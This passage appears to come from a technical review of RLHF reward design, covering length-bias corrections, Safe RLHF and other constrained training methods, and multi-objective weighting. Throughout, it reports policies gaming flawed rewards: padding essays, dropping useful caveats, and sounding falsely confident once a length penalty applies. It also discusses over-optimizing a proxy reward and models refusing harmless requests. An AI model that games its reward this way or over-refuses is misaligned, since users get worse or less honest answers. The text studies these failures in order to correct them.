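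A fixed correction causes more trouble when b depends on the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the helpfulness model adds 0.9 points per hundred tokens on essays and 0.2 on factual questions.

| Prompt | Helpfulness score | Total with a fixed weight of −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | q + 0.9L | q + 0.3L |
| Factual question | q + 0.2L | q − 0.4L |

After the correction, 300 tokens of filler still add 0.9 points to the essay's reward. With β = 0.5, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the padded essay over the plain one by about 6. On the factual question, a 200-token caveat gains 0.5 for quality but loses 0.8 for length, so the answer without it has the higher total. The original reward overrated length on both kinds of prompt. The corrected reward still leads the policy to pad essays, and it now also leads the policy to leave useful caveats out of factual answers.

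No single fixed weight removes the length bias from both essays and factual questions. A weight of −0.55 leaves +0.35 on essays and −0.35 on factual questions, which average to zero if the two are equally common. A developer who checked only the average would conclude that the bias was gone. Separate weights of −0.9 for essays and −0.2 for factual questions would remove it from both. A single weight would be enough if the helpfulness model's length slope were the same everywhere.

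### Comparing answers at equal length

Estimating b means working out how a score would change if only the length changed. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar question about whole models. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, and a GPT-4 judge estimates the probability that each answer is better. Its developers at first didn't control for length because human annotators showed length biases similar to the judge's. However, when the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, was compared with its own ordinary answers, its win rate was 22.9% if told to be concise and 64.3% if told to be detailed.

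Their correction fits a regression to the judge's preferences, which in simplified notation is

P(model's answer preferred) = σ( θ + φ tanh(Δℓ / s) + ψ γₓ ).

Here Δℓ is the difference in length between the two answers and s is its standard deviation. The term γₓ measures how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, θ stands for the model's general quality, and φ and ψ are fitted coefficients. The tanh function flattens out, so a difference of two standard deviations counts only about 1.27 times as much as a difference of one. Setting Δℓ to zero gives an estimated win rate at equal length.

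With this correction, the GPT-4 model's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was instructed to be concise or detailed. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07). This closer agreement with human votes suggests that the correction removes more error than useful signal, though the voters may also be biased.

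The method assumes that answers should be compared at equal length, which Dubois and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. If a model writes more because it explains more, the regression may attribute part of its advantage to length and remove it. The coefficient φ is the same for all 805 instructions, so an essay and a factual question get the same correction. The estimate can also be gamed. Cutting most GPT-4 answers down to a few characters raised the corrected win rate to 25.9%, compared with 3.7% without length control, because the regression attributed the poor results to shortness. Restricting the size of φ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

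### Taking length out of the reward

A fixed penalty on length is the simplest way to correct the reward used in training. A developer who uses one assumes that every extra token inflates the score by the same amount, at every length and on every prompt, and that they know that amount in the units of their reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tried one penalty, 0.001 points per character, on many reward models. When they used the models to rank chatbots, the penalty usually helped, but it made one model's rankings worse and had no effect on another's. They attribute this to differences in the scale of the scores.

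Singhal and colleagues scaled their length penalty by the standard deviation of the rewards, which put it in the same units as the reward. Training still failed to raise the reward on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the penalty cut responses from 94 tokens to 72, and the model trained with it won only 44% of comparisons against the model trained without it.

They also tried to remove the bias from the preference data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, this lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length hardly changed. The results on Stack suggest that a reward model can train a better policy even if it predicts biased labels less accurately. Its accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the policy trained on it wrote 148 tokens instead of 257 and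 won 57% of comparisons with the policy trained on the standard reward model.

*ODIN* (2024) keeps all the data and splits the reward model's output in two. One output, r_Q, is for quality and the other, r_L, is for length. Their sum has to predict people's choices, and training also minimises

|corr(r_Q, ℓ)| − corr(r_L, ℓ),

which pushes the quality score towards zero correlation with length and the length score towards perfect correlation. A further term keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. The length score then goes in the bin, and only r_Q trains the policy. This assumes that whatever correlates with length is unwanted. If thorough answers are both longer and better, some of their credit ends up in the output that the developers throw away.

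Reducing the reward's correlation with length to nearly zero lowered its predictive accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.2% on a test set in which people had chosen the longer response 66% of the time. Policies trained on r_Q also beat policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty when their responses had similar average lengths. GPT-4 and a panel of eight college students both preferred the r_Q policies' responses, although the students had been told to value brevity. *ODIN* suggests that a linear penalty does less well because it can remove only a linear relationship.

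But the near-zero correlation overstates the reduction in length bias. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is right, minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is right. By this measure, the ordinary reward model in *ODIN* has a bias of 47.5 points (86.8% minus 39.3%), and the quality output still has a bias of 37 points (82.4% minus 45.4%). The same figures imply that the quality output picks the longer response in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for the human labellers.

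*ODIN* calculates the correlation over batches that mix prompts, so it can be zero even when the longer response usually wins. For example, if prompts that call for long answers tend to get lower scores overall, this can cancel a bonus for the longer response within each prompt. The policy learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt, so the pooled correlation includes differences that have no effect on training. The 73% isn't proof of bias either, since many of those longer responses were probably better.

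Huang, Qiu and colleagues replace the straight-line penalty with a curve. For each response, they estimate the average score of other responses of about the same length, using a regression that weights the nearest lengths most heavily, and subtract that average from the response's score. The correction can be steep at 200 characters and flat at 2,000, or change direction, and it takes its scale from the reward model's own scores. The method needs no retraining and processes 300,000 responses in about 30 seconds on one processor.

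They tested the curve on 33 reward models with RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench2. It reduced the average size of the correlation with length from 0.293 to 0.023, while the fixed penalty reduced it only to 0.209 because it made some models favour short responses. Applying the curve after a fixed penalty raised the average RewardBench score by 3.11 points, and no model lost more than about 1 point. Using corrected rather than uncorrected scores to choose good and bad examples for preference training raised length-controlled win rates by about 9.5 points for one language model and 7 for another. That measure somewhat favours this type of method, since it also removes the effect of length. The training lowered performance on eight general benchmarks, and both the corrected scores and the fixed penalty reduced that loss.

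This correction depends on responses of different lengths being equally good on average. Where longer responses are better, the curve removes reward for quality along with reward for length itself. A single curve also can't apply different corrections to an essay and an answer to a factual question when both are the same length.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) applied the curve to five reward models and compared responses to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval instructions, the average size of the pooled correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four newer models now gave longer responses lower scores, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On grade-school mathematics, all five models gave longer responses higher scores after the correction. As in the essay and factual-question example,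 the errors went in opposite directions on different kinds of prompt. Picking the best of several responses by corrected score lowered quality on AlpacaEval for two models and raised it for two others. On mathematics, it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for one model.

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal state instead of its score. They average its activations over padded correct answers and over concise correct answers, and treat the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents padding. They then remove the component along that direction from the activations for each new response. The method relies on a single direction capturing most of the bias. Because the padded and concise answers solve the same problem and are both correct, length is less likely to be confused with correctness than in the other methods.

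Within prompts, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on mathematics. Accuracy in choosing the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, while RewardBench2 accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers had to build a new direction from AlpacaEval prompts to get the AlpacaEval result, so the correction didn't carry over directly from mathematics to general requests. Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers, so independent tests of the method would be useful.

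### Training against a length penalty

A policy can respond to a corrected reward in ways that tests of the reward model don't reveal. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a reward model's score minus a fixed penalty per token, using four random seeds for each setting.

| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
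| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |

After training with the penalty, the model's responses were 17% shorter, and it was less accurate and more confident, though its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused the shift.

Lamparth and colleagues explain this as one bias replacing another. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" use tokens, and reward models already give them lower scores. In tests by Fein and colleagues, reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer included an expression of doubt. Once the policy can no longer earn reward by writing more, it can earn reward by sounding certain, which takes few tokens. This explains the confidence better than it explains the lost accuracy, which may also come from leaving out reasoning that helps the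 model reach the right fact.

The reward model in this experiment was the same Skywork model that gave lower scores to padded answers in mathematics, so b in the formula above may already have been zero or negative on some prompts. If so, the penalty on those prompts was a preference for brevity, although the researchers had introduced it as a correction.

They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can rule out such side effects, even if it includes a perfect measure of quality. They construct four starting policies for which the reward model, the correction and all the test results are identical, but training improves the responses in some cases and harms them in others. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough information about the trained policy to show that it had removed a bias without creating or strengthening another. A developer who adds a verbosity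 weight therefore needs to measure the accuracy, confidence and length of the trained model's responses.

### Does the right length depend on the request?

The case against a fixed verbosity weight depends on how much the preferred length, or the error in scoring it, varies between requests. There is little direct evidence of this. Typical responses in the training data used by Singhal and colleagues range from 45 tokens in RLCD to 236 in Stack, and the labels favour the longer response more often in some datasets than in others. But the datasets also have different kinds of judges, so the type of request may not be the cause. The opposite errors on AlpacaEval and mathematics are stronger evidence, because the reward models and the correction method were the same. They show that the scoring error varies, but are little evidence of what readers want.

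*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) varies the length correction by type of task. Each model answered the same cases under several instructions about verbosity, and the developers then fitted the relation between score and length separately for each model and each level of task. Because the model and cases stay the same while length varies, the slope is better evidence of the effect of length than a correlation across unrelated responses would be. Each level also has its own reference length, at which a response is neither penalised nor credited, and for the standardised clinical scenarios this was 1,151 characters.

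This is close to what the essay and factual-question example requires, with a separate slope for each kind of prompt, but the benchmark uses it to grade models, not to train them. The reference length is the median length of ten language models' default answers. If all ten models tend to write too much, the benchmark treats an overlong answer as the right length.

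## Training experiments: fixed penalties against limits

A developer can set a limit on harm and let the training algorithm find the penalty. In theory, a limit on average harm leads to the same ideal policy as a fixed weighted sum with the right weight. In the best-known training experiment, however, all seven fixed weights did worse than a limit. Later experiments have mostly compared one kind of limit with another.

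### Safe RLHF

For *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a thorough answer ranks above a refusal on helpfulness but below it on harmlessness. The workers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

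The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harm score comes from a cost model, which learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safe/unsafe labels. The labels push the scores of unsafe answers above 0 and those of safe answers below 0. This gives the score a meaningful zero, which a plain Bradley-Terry model lacks, so a developer can set a limit on average cost and know roughly what that limit means.

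During training, the Lagrange multiplier λ changes after each policy update:

λ_new = λ × exp( α λ (average cost − limit) ).

Here α is the step size, and the average is a moving average over recent answers. In the first round, λ started at 1, α was 0.01 and the limit was 0. An average cost of 2 would therefore have raised λ by about 2% in one update, and an average of −2 would have lowered it by about as much. The policy trains on (r − λc) / (1 + λ), where r is the helpfulness score and c is the cost. Dividing by 1 + λ makes the two weights add up to 1, so a rising λ moves weight from helpfulness to safety without making the rewards larger relative to the KL penalty.

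Dai and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and ran three rounds of labelling and training. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the starting model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. When humans compared the models' answers, the Elo rating, a score computed from head-to-head comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. These gains correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80% against the starting model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the implied win rates were about 80% and 82%.

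This improvement can't be credited to the updated multiplier alone. Each round also used new preference data and new scoring models, and from the second round on, researchers searched for prompts that still made the model give harmful answers. They also tightened the limit by hand, from 0 to −3, after the first round.

### Seven fixed weights

To test the multiplier itself, Dai and colleagues trained models on r − νc with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of Alpaca-7B. Models trained with weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved in either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but smaller improvements than Safe RLHF.

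This result doesn't contradict the theory, under which some fixed weight matches the limit, because seven values can easily miss that weight. The table shows how the seven values cover the range. Its last column gives the KL strength rescaled so that the reward weights add up to 1, assuming that the fixed-weight runs used the raw sum r − νc with the standard KL strength of 0.1.

| Fixed weight ν | Safety's share of the weight | KL strength after rescaling |
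|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.067 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.050 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.033 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.017 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.009 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.001 |

Four of the seven weights give safety either 1% or more than 80% of the total. Only three lie in the middle, where small changes can matter most, as in the earlier two-response example. A weight of 1.4 might have done much better than 1 or 2.

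The comparison may also mix the effect of fixing the weight with the effect of changing the KL strength. Safe RLHF splits the KL penalty between the reward and the cost and then divides by 1 + λ, which keeps the KL strength at 0.05 for every λ. If the fixed-weight runs used the raw sum, only the run at ν = 1 had the same KL strength. The run at ν = 100 would have had a penalty about 50 times weaker, so its poor balance could be partly due to the model drifting far from its starting point. A fairer sweep would divide every fixed-weight reward by 1 + ν.

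Even with a finer grid and matched KL penalties, a limit could still outperform a fixed penalty in these experiments. The theory describes the policy at the end of perfect training, while these runs lasted a few passes over the prompts. A multiplier can rise while many answers are harmful and fall once the model meets the limit, and the final policy depends on how the multiplier changed throughout training. Run-to-run variation could also affect the results, as it may have in the experiments by Maura-Rivero and colleagues.

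The direct test would be to freeze λ at its final value from a Safe RLHF run and train again from the same starting model with the same rescaling. If the frozen run did equally well, the benefit of Safe RLHF would be that it finds a good weight without a sweep. If it did worse, changing the weight during training would itself be useful. It would be best to do another run with λ frozen at its average over the later updates, because the final value could be an unusually high or low point in a cycle.

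Some evidence comes from methods that calculate the multiplier, λ, in advance. Huang and colleagues trained one-shot models with a constant λ, and the models nearly met their limits. Chittepu and colleagues' method, LARA (Lagrangian Reward Augmentation), uses a calculated λ to choose among sampled answers. They compared it with Safe RLHF on 1,024 test prompts, using 3-billion-parameter models.

LARA, which uses the calculated λ to choose the best sample, balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged. Safe RLHF had the best balance overall, according to both the dedicated scoring models and GPT-4o mini. But Safe RLHF changes what the model writes, while LARA can only select from the starting model's answers, so the gap between them is weak evidence about whether a moving multiplier beats a constant one.

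Chittepu and colleagues also used the calculated λ to steer the model one token at a time. The results depended heavily on how they scored unfinished answers. Two of the three versions did poorly on helpfulness, in part because reward models trained on complete answers are unreliable on fragments. The version that predicted the eventual reward did better, which suggests that the benefit of a good weight depends on the accuracy of the scores it multiplies.

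### Limits on how far to trust a reward

Developers can also use a limit to stop training before a reward model becomes misleading. Moskovitz and colleagues introduced such a method in 2023, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implements it with a single reward model. As training raises a reward, the quality of the answers usually rises at first. Past some score, quality stops improving or falls while the reward keeps rising. Moskovitz and colleagues call this score the proxy point.

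To find it, the developer trains a model on the reward without a KL penalty and plots the reward against a more trusted measure of quality. A second training run then aims for the score at the proxy point while staying as close as possible to the starting model. In symbols, it solves

minimise KL( π ‖ π_ref ), subject to E[ r(x, y) ] = θ,

where θ is the score at the proxy point. The Lagrange multiplier μ grows while the reward is below θ and shrinks once the reward passes it. For any fixed μ, the ideal policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(μ r), which is the ordinary RLHF solution with β = 1/μ. With one reward, the limit is therefore a way of choosing the KL strength.

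With several rewards, each has its own target and multiplier, and the ideal policy again maximises a fixed linear mixture of the rewards. Multipliers can be negative. For instance, if training for helpfulness makes answers longer than the length target, the multiplier on length becomes negative and penalises length. The developer sets the average answer length and doesn't need to know in advance whether its multiplier should be positive or negative.

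The targets are harder to set when rewards rise together. The earlier helpfulness score was q + 0.6L, where q is quality and L is length in hundreds of tokens. Suppose that in training on helpfulness alone, quality stops improving at a score of 3, with answers averaging 200 tokens, so q is 1.8. In training on length alone, the best average is 250 tokens. If the developer then trains on both rewards with those targets, a score of 3 at 250 tokens means that q is only 1.5. Getting q back to 1.8 would require a helpfulness target of 3.3. Because the proxy point for one reward depends on the other rewards, a developer has to measure the points together, which takes many more runs.

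The method also requires a trusted measure of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* uses a separate "gold" model for this. A real project would probably use human ratings, which are expensive to collect for every candidate target.

### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

Safe RLHF limits only the average cost across answers, so answers with very negative costs can offset harmful ones. Suppose answers to innocent prompts have a cost of −10 and harmful answers to dangerous prompts have a cost of 4. If only 29% of the training prompts are innocent, the model can give a harmful answer to every dangerous prompt and still keep the average below the limit of 0. The multiplier then falls because the limit has been met.

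Rectified policy optimisation removes this credit by charging for violations prompt by prompt. In the example, it counts the cost on a dangerous prompt as 4 and the cost on an innocent one as 0, so adding innocent prompts can't cancel a violation. If the developer applies the same idea to each answer with a constant weight, the reward becomes

r(x, y) − λ max( c(x, y), 0 ).

This is still a fixed weighted sum, but of helpfulness and a clipped harm score. Once an answer is safe enough, clipping removes any further reward for making it more harmless, which should reduce the pressure to refuse. A fixed weight on the clipped score can therefore avoid over-rewarding harmlessness, a problem that remains when training updates a multiplier on the raw score.

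A different approach, from Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deals with uncertainty about the average. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts that training never uses. After training, it calculates the average cost on those prompts and adds a margin of

t × s / √m,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of prompts, and t depends on the desired confidence. If the total is above the limit, the method returns no model. With a standard deviation of 5, 4,000 prompts and 90% confidence, the margin is about 0.1. A model with an average cost of −0.2 would then pass a limit of 0, and one with an average of −0.05 would fail.

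To make passing likely, HC-RLHF also trains against a stricter limit, which requires the average cost plus K standard deviations to stay below the threshold. This partly prevents safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones, since a mixture of very high and very low costs has a large standard deviation. If half the answers have a cost of −10 and half have a cost of 4, the average is −3 and the standard deviation is 7. With batches of 64 answers, the paper's formula gives K ≈ 0.69, and the mixture fails a limit of 0 because −3 + 0.69 × 7 is about 1.8. But with batches of 1,024, K is about 0.2 and the same mixture passes. The extra term is meant to cover estimation error, so it protects less against bad individual answers as the estimates improve.

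In the main comparison, GPT-4 judged answers from Llama-3.2-3B models trained with HC-RLHF and with Safe RLHF. On 100 prompts, HC-RLHF won 55 and lost 30 on helpfulness, and won 46 and lost 29 on harmlessness. The harmlessness difference is only marginally larger than chance would explain. The helpfulness difference is clearer but harder to attribute to HC-RLHF's stricter limit. Every policy that meets the stricter limit also meets Safe RLHF's limit, so the best policy under the stricter limit can't score higher on the training objective than the best policy under Safe RLHF's. The helpfulness gain most likely comes from incidental differences between the two training runs.

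In 30 trials, each training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. That is just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below the guaranteed 10%. In another test, with one run per limit, HC-RLHF met all five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12.

These numbers are weaker evidence about harm than they look. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model for HC-RLHF only on rankings, without the safe/unsafe labels, so the zero point of its scores is arbitrary. The test can show with high confidence that the average cost is below 0, but not that a cost of 0 is safe. The test also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test set.

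Another method, RAD (Chittepu and colleagues, 2026), constrains the whole distribution of costs using a condition called dominance. In the simplest form of dominance, the trained model may not exceed any cost level more often than a reference model does. If the reference model's cost is above 5 on 1% of answers, for example, the trained model's cost may be above 5 on at most 1%. Very safe answers then can't make up for very harmful ones. But a reference like Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful answers to about half the evaluation prompts, would allow the trained model to be harmful equally often.

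Limits of this form also reduce to a fixed reward. Each cost level has its own multiplier, and the multipliers for all the levels an answer exceeds add up to a penalty h(c) that rises with the answer's cost c. The ideal policy then maximises r − h(c) with the usual KL penalty. The weights are still fixed, as in the ordinary sum, but the penalty has a different shape, which may be steep for severe harm and nearly flat for mild harm.

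### Charging only above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the weight constant but switch the penalty off when the model meets the limit. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − λ max( E[ c(x, y) ] − d, 0 ),

where d is the limit. In practice, the algorithm calculates the average cost of each training batch and applies the penalty only if that average exceeds d. It doesn't check each answer separately, so safe answers in a batch can still offset unsafe ones.

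Switching the penalty off below the limit means the developer doesn't have to get the weight exactly right. In the earlier comply/decline example, the model may comply at most 30% of the time, and the right multiplier is about 1.42. A plain weighted sum with a weight of 20 would stop it from complying almost entirely. With the penalty switched off below the limit, any weight of 1.42 or more leads to 30% compliance, because complying more often increases the total reward only until the model reaches the limit. With a weight of 20, the penalty would be on in only about 7% of updates once training settled, which gives an average weight of about 1.4. The algorithm is then much like one whose multiplier jumps between 0 and 20.

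Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model. They argue that ranking safe answers against each other can push the cost of one of them above 0, into the unsafe range, because five answers produce ten comparisons but only five labels. In their worked example, the less safe of two safe answers ends up with a cost of 0.1. However, Dai and colleagues' training formula counts both answers' labels with every comparison. If we redo the example with equal numbers of comparisons and labels, the cost is −0.45, which is in the safe range.

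Their measurements, if correct, are more worrying for Safe RLHF. On 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF test data, they found its cost model labelled 422 of the 466 safe answers as unsafe. That implies an accuracy of about 58%, while Dai and colleagues reported between 85% and 96% for their cost models. A gap this large suggests the two groups used different model versions or cut-offs.

The replacement cost model starts from Llama 2 Chat, which had already had safety training, and is trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. It returns a probability of harm between 0 and 1. Pandit and colleagues trained policies with each combination of cost model and objective, and people judged the answers. JailbreakBench is a public set of 200 prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model. The figures in brackets are the percentages of answers that were both safe and helpful.

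| Cost model | Objective | Safe on their own prompts | Safe on JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Updated multiplier | 64.0% (59.2%) | 57.0% (47.0%) |
| Safe RLHF | Penalty above the limit | 70.3% (63.0%) | 67.5% (62.5%) |
| New | Updated multiplier | 75.3% (65.6%) | 71.0% (64.5%) |
| New | Penalty above the limit | 93.6% (90.3%) | 91.5% (85.5%) |

On both sets of prompts, changing the cost model alone helped slightly more than changing the objective alone, and changing both helped much more than expected from the two separate gains. WildGuard, an independent safety classifier, ranked the four policies in the same order on JailbreakBench. These results are good evidence that the complete method makes this model safer, and that the quality of the harm score matters at least as much as how training enforces the limit.

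The table doesn't compare the new objective with a fixed penalty of 20 that is always on, so the gain could come from switching the penalty off below the limit or just from a heavier penalty. The published settings list the limit d as −0.4 or −0.5. The minus sign is probably a difference in notation, since Pandit and colleagues elsewhere treat scores below 0.5 as safe. If the limit really were negative, every batch would exceed it, because a probability can't be negative, and the penalty would never switch off. CS-RLHF would then be an ordinary fixed linear mixture, and the best result in the table would come from a fixed weight.

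Another result fits poorly with a penalty that switches off. Raising λ to 30 moved all the answers into the safe region but made many of them less helpful. In theory, any weight above the right multiplier gives the same policy, so going from 20 to 30 should have changed nothing. Imperfect training could explain the drop, because a larger penalty produces larger corrections whenever a batch goes over the limit. The paper's theorem doesn't settle the matter, because for rewards between 0 and 10, a weight of 20 guarantees only that the average cost is at most 0.5 over the limit, which is half the cost scale.

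### Comparing the evidence

The experiments differ in so many ways that their scores can't be compared directly.

| Method | Limit | Size of trained or steered model | Main comparison | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average cost | 7 billion | Seven fixed weights | GPT-4 |
| HC-RLHF | Average cost plus a margin | 1.5 to 3 billion | Safe RLHF | GPT-4 and the training score models |
| CS-RLHF | Average cost, with no charge below the limit | 7 billion | Safe RLHF | People and WildGuard |
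| LARA | Average cost, through a calculated constant weight | 3 billion | Safe RLHF and weights of 0 and 2 | Separate score models and GPT-4o mini |

All of these models are small by current standards. Three of the four experiments use Safe RLHF as a baseline, and beating it shows that one limit or cost model works better than another, but not whether either works better than a well-chosen fixed sum. Researchers also train this baseline themselves, and they can easily tune it badly because it has several step sizes and thresholds. The seven-weight sweep is therefore the main training evidence here against fixed penalties, and it is fairly weak.

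The choice of judge can also change the result. If Dai and colleagues' GPT-4 judge blended helpfulness with harmlessness, as GPT-4o mini seems to have done in the LARA experiment, the differences between their fixed-weight models might look smaller than they were. Human judgements of those models, particularly the ones at weights 1 and 2, would help check this.

Over-refusal needs its own measurement, because a model can improve its average harmlessness by refusing harmless requests. Helpfulness ratings capture some of this only if the test prompts include harmless requests that sound dangerous. The XSTest benchmark has 250 such prompts, along with 200 harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues had people check both models' answers.

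| Model | Harmless prompts handled correctly (of 250) | Harmful prompts correctly refused (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 221 | 179 |
| CS-RLHF | 225 | 191 |

CS-RLHF refused more of the harmful prompts without refusing more of the harmless ones, but the difference of four harmless prompts is too small to show an improvement in over-refusal. Safe RLHF's 221 correct answers are also hard to reconcile with a cost model that supposedly labels about 90% of safe answers unsafe, since training against such a model should have produced many more refusals.

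## Training experiments: sweeping the weights and changing them during training

The seven fixed weights in the Safe RLHF experiment were only a baseline for another method. Other researchers sweep the weights to produce a family of models, each with a different balance between the rewards. Several recent methods instead adjust training while a single model learns, and they usually beat fixed weights in the papers that introduce them. Often, though, the winning model scores higher on every reward. That model would also score higher under any sum with positive weights, so the result suggests better training rather than a trade-off that the sum can't express.

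### Four ways to train a family of models

Multi-objective RLHF is the direct way to produce models with different trade-offs. The developer trains a separate model on the weighted sum for each set of weights, so eleven sets take eleven training runs. In 2023 and 2024, researchers proposed ways to get a similar range of models with less computation.

MODPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, does without reinforcement learning. It uses the formula for the ideal policy, which links a fixed linear mixture to the policy's own probabilities:

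w_h r_h(x, y) + w_s r_s(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a constant for each prompt.

Take two responses to the same prompt, and let d be the difference between their values of log(π / π_ref). The constant cancels, which leaves

helpfulness gap = ( β d − w_s × safety gap ) / w_h.

MODPO uses a safety reward model to score the difference in safety between two responses, then uses that score to derive the difference in helpfulness. It puts the helpfulness difference into the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the policy until the Bradley-Terry model predicts which response people found more helpful. Each set of weights still needs its own training run, but the runs are simpler.

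Rewarded soups, a 2023 method from Ramé and colleagues, needs fewer training runs. It trains one model per reward from a common starting point, then averages the models' parameters. An average that is 70% helpfulness model and 30% safety model is used in place of a model trained at weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The two would match exactly if a model's parameters were its log-probabilities, because the ideal policy's log-probabilities change linearly with the weights, apart from a constant for each prompt. A real network's log-probabilities don't change linearly with its parameters, so the averaged model can differ from the trained one. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, merging separately trained models can fail to give a Pareto-optimal policy. The proof doesn't show how often this happens, but averaging parameters gave by far the worst front in the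 SURF experiment.

For Rewards-in-Context (2024), Yang and colleagues wrote each response's reward scores into the prompt and fine-tuned one model on this data, so that a user can later ask for the scores they want. *Conditional Language Policy* also trains a single steerable model, but gives it the weights as an input. In an experiment with one reward for whether a text's claims follow from its source and another for word overlap with a reference text, this model's front dominated that of rewarded soups. Both methods aim to maximize the weighted sum, so the sum can't explain why rewarded soups did worse.

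### Hypervolume and what a dominated curve means

Researchers often compare fronts by hypervolume, the measure used in the SURF experiment. With two rewards, it is the area covered by rectangles that each have the reference point at one corner and a model's pair of scores at the opposite corner, with overlaps counted once. With three rewards, it is the volume covered by the corresponding boxes.

Policies A, B and C from the first table have scores of (9, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 9). With (0, 0) as the reference point, they cover an area of 41, or 32 without B. Policy D, at (4, 4), adds no area because its rectangle lies inside B's.

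The result depends on the reference point. If it is (2, 2) instead, A and C cover no area and B alone covers 9. The result also depends on how many models the researcher plots. With the original reference point, A and C together cover 32. Adding a third policy that chooses between them by coin toss raises the area to 44.25, although anyone with both models could already do this. A sweep of sixty weights will therefore usually have a larger hypervolume than a sweep of six, even if the training is identical.

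A larger hypervolume often means that one method's curve lies above and to the right of another's. Suppose training with equal weights produces a model that scores (5, 5) on two rewards, and another method produces one that scores (6, 6). The second model has a higher weighted total for any positive weights. The first run therefore didn't maximise its objective, unless the second model moved so much further from the reference model that the KL penalty outweighs its higher rewards. With a longer run or a better learning rate, training with equal weights might have produced the second model too.

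To test whether a rival model reveals a real limit of the weighted sum, one can compare its weighted total with the best total in the sweep at many weights. If the rival scores higher at some weight, the sweep was undertrained or too coarse there. If it scores lower at every weight but no model in the sweep beats it on both rewards, it sits in a dent, like B. Even then, choosing at random between two of the sweep's models would give better average rewards.

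### An optimisation gap and a geometric gap

*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment* (ICLR 2026) makes a similar distinction for models that take the user's preferred weights as an input and trade helpfulness against harmlessness. It identifies an optimisation gap, where conflicting gradients lead to fragmented behaviour across preferences, and a geometric gap, where a weighted sum can't recover the non-convex parts of the front. Closing only one gap was not enough in its setting, so it evaluates a method that combines meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new tasks, with a way of combining rewards that accounts for the front's shape.

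The two gaps are hard to tell apart on a plot. If models with intermediate reward weights are harder to train, their scores will be too low, and the plotted front will have a dent that better training would remove. A true dent in average scores can occur only if the policy can't mix its behaviours freely, as the convexity results showed. Improving the front with a shape-aware rule doesn't establish which gap caused the dent, because the rule also changes the gradients and may just make training easier.

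### Scaling the reward by progress

Lu and colleagues adjust the reward during training. In their main experiments, they gave Qwen3-8B problems from Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and scored its responses with three pass-or-fail rewards. The accuracy reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. The conciseness reward depends on how the response's length compares with the average length of earlier responses, and the clarity reward depends on whether the response has explicit steps marked by words such as "first" and "second".

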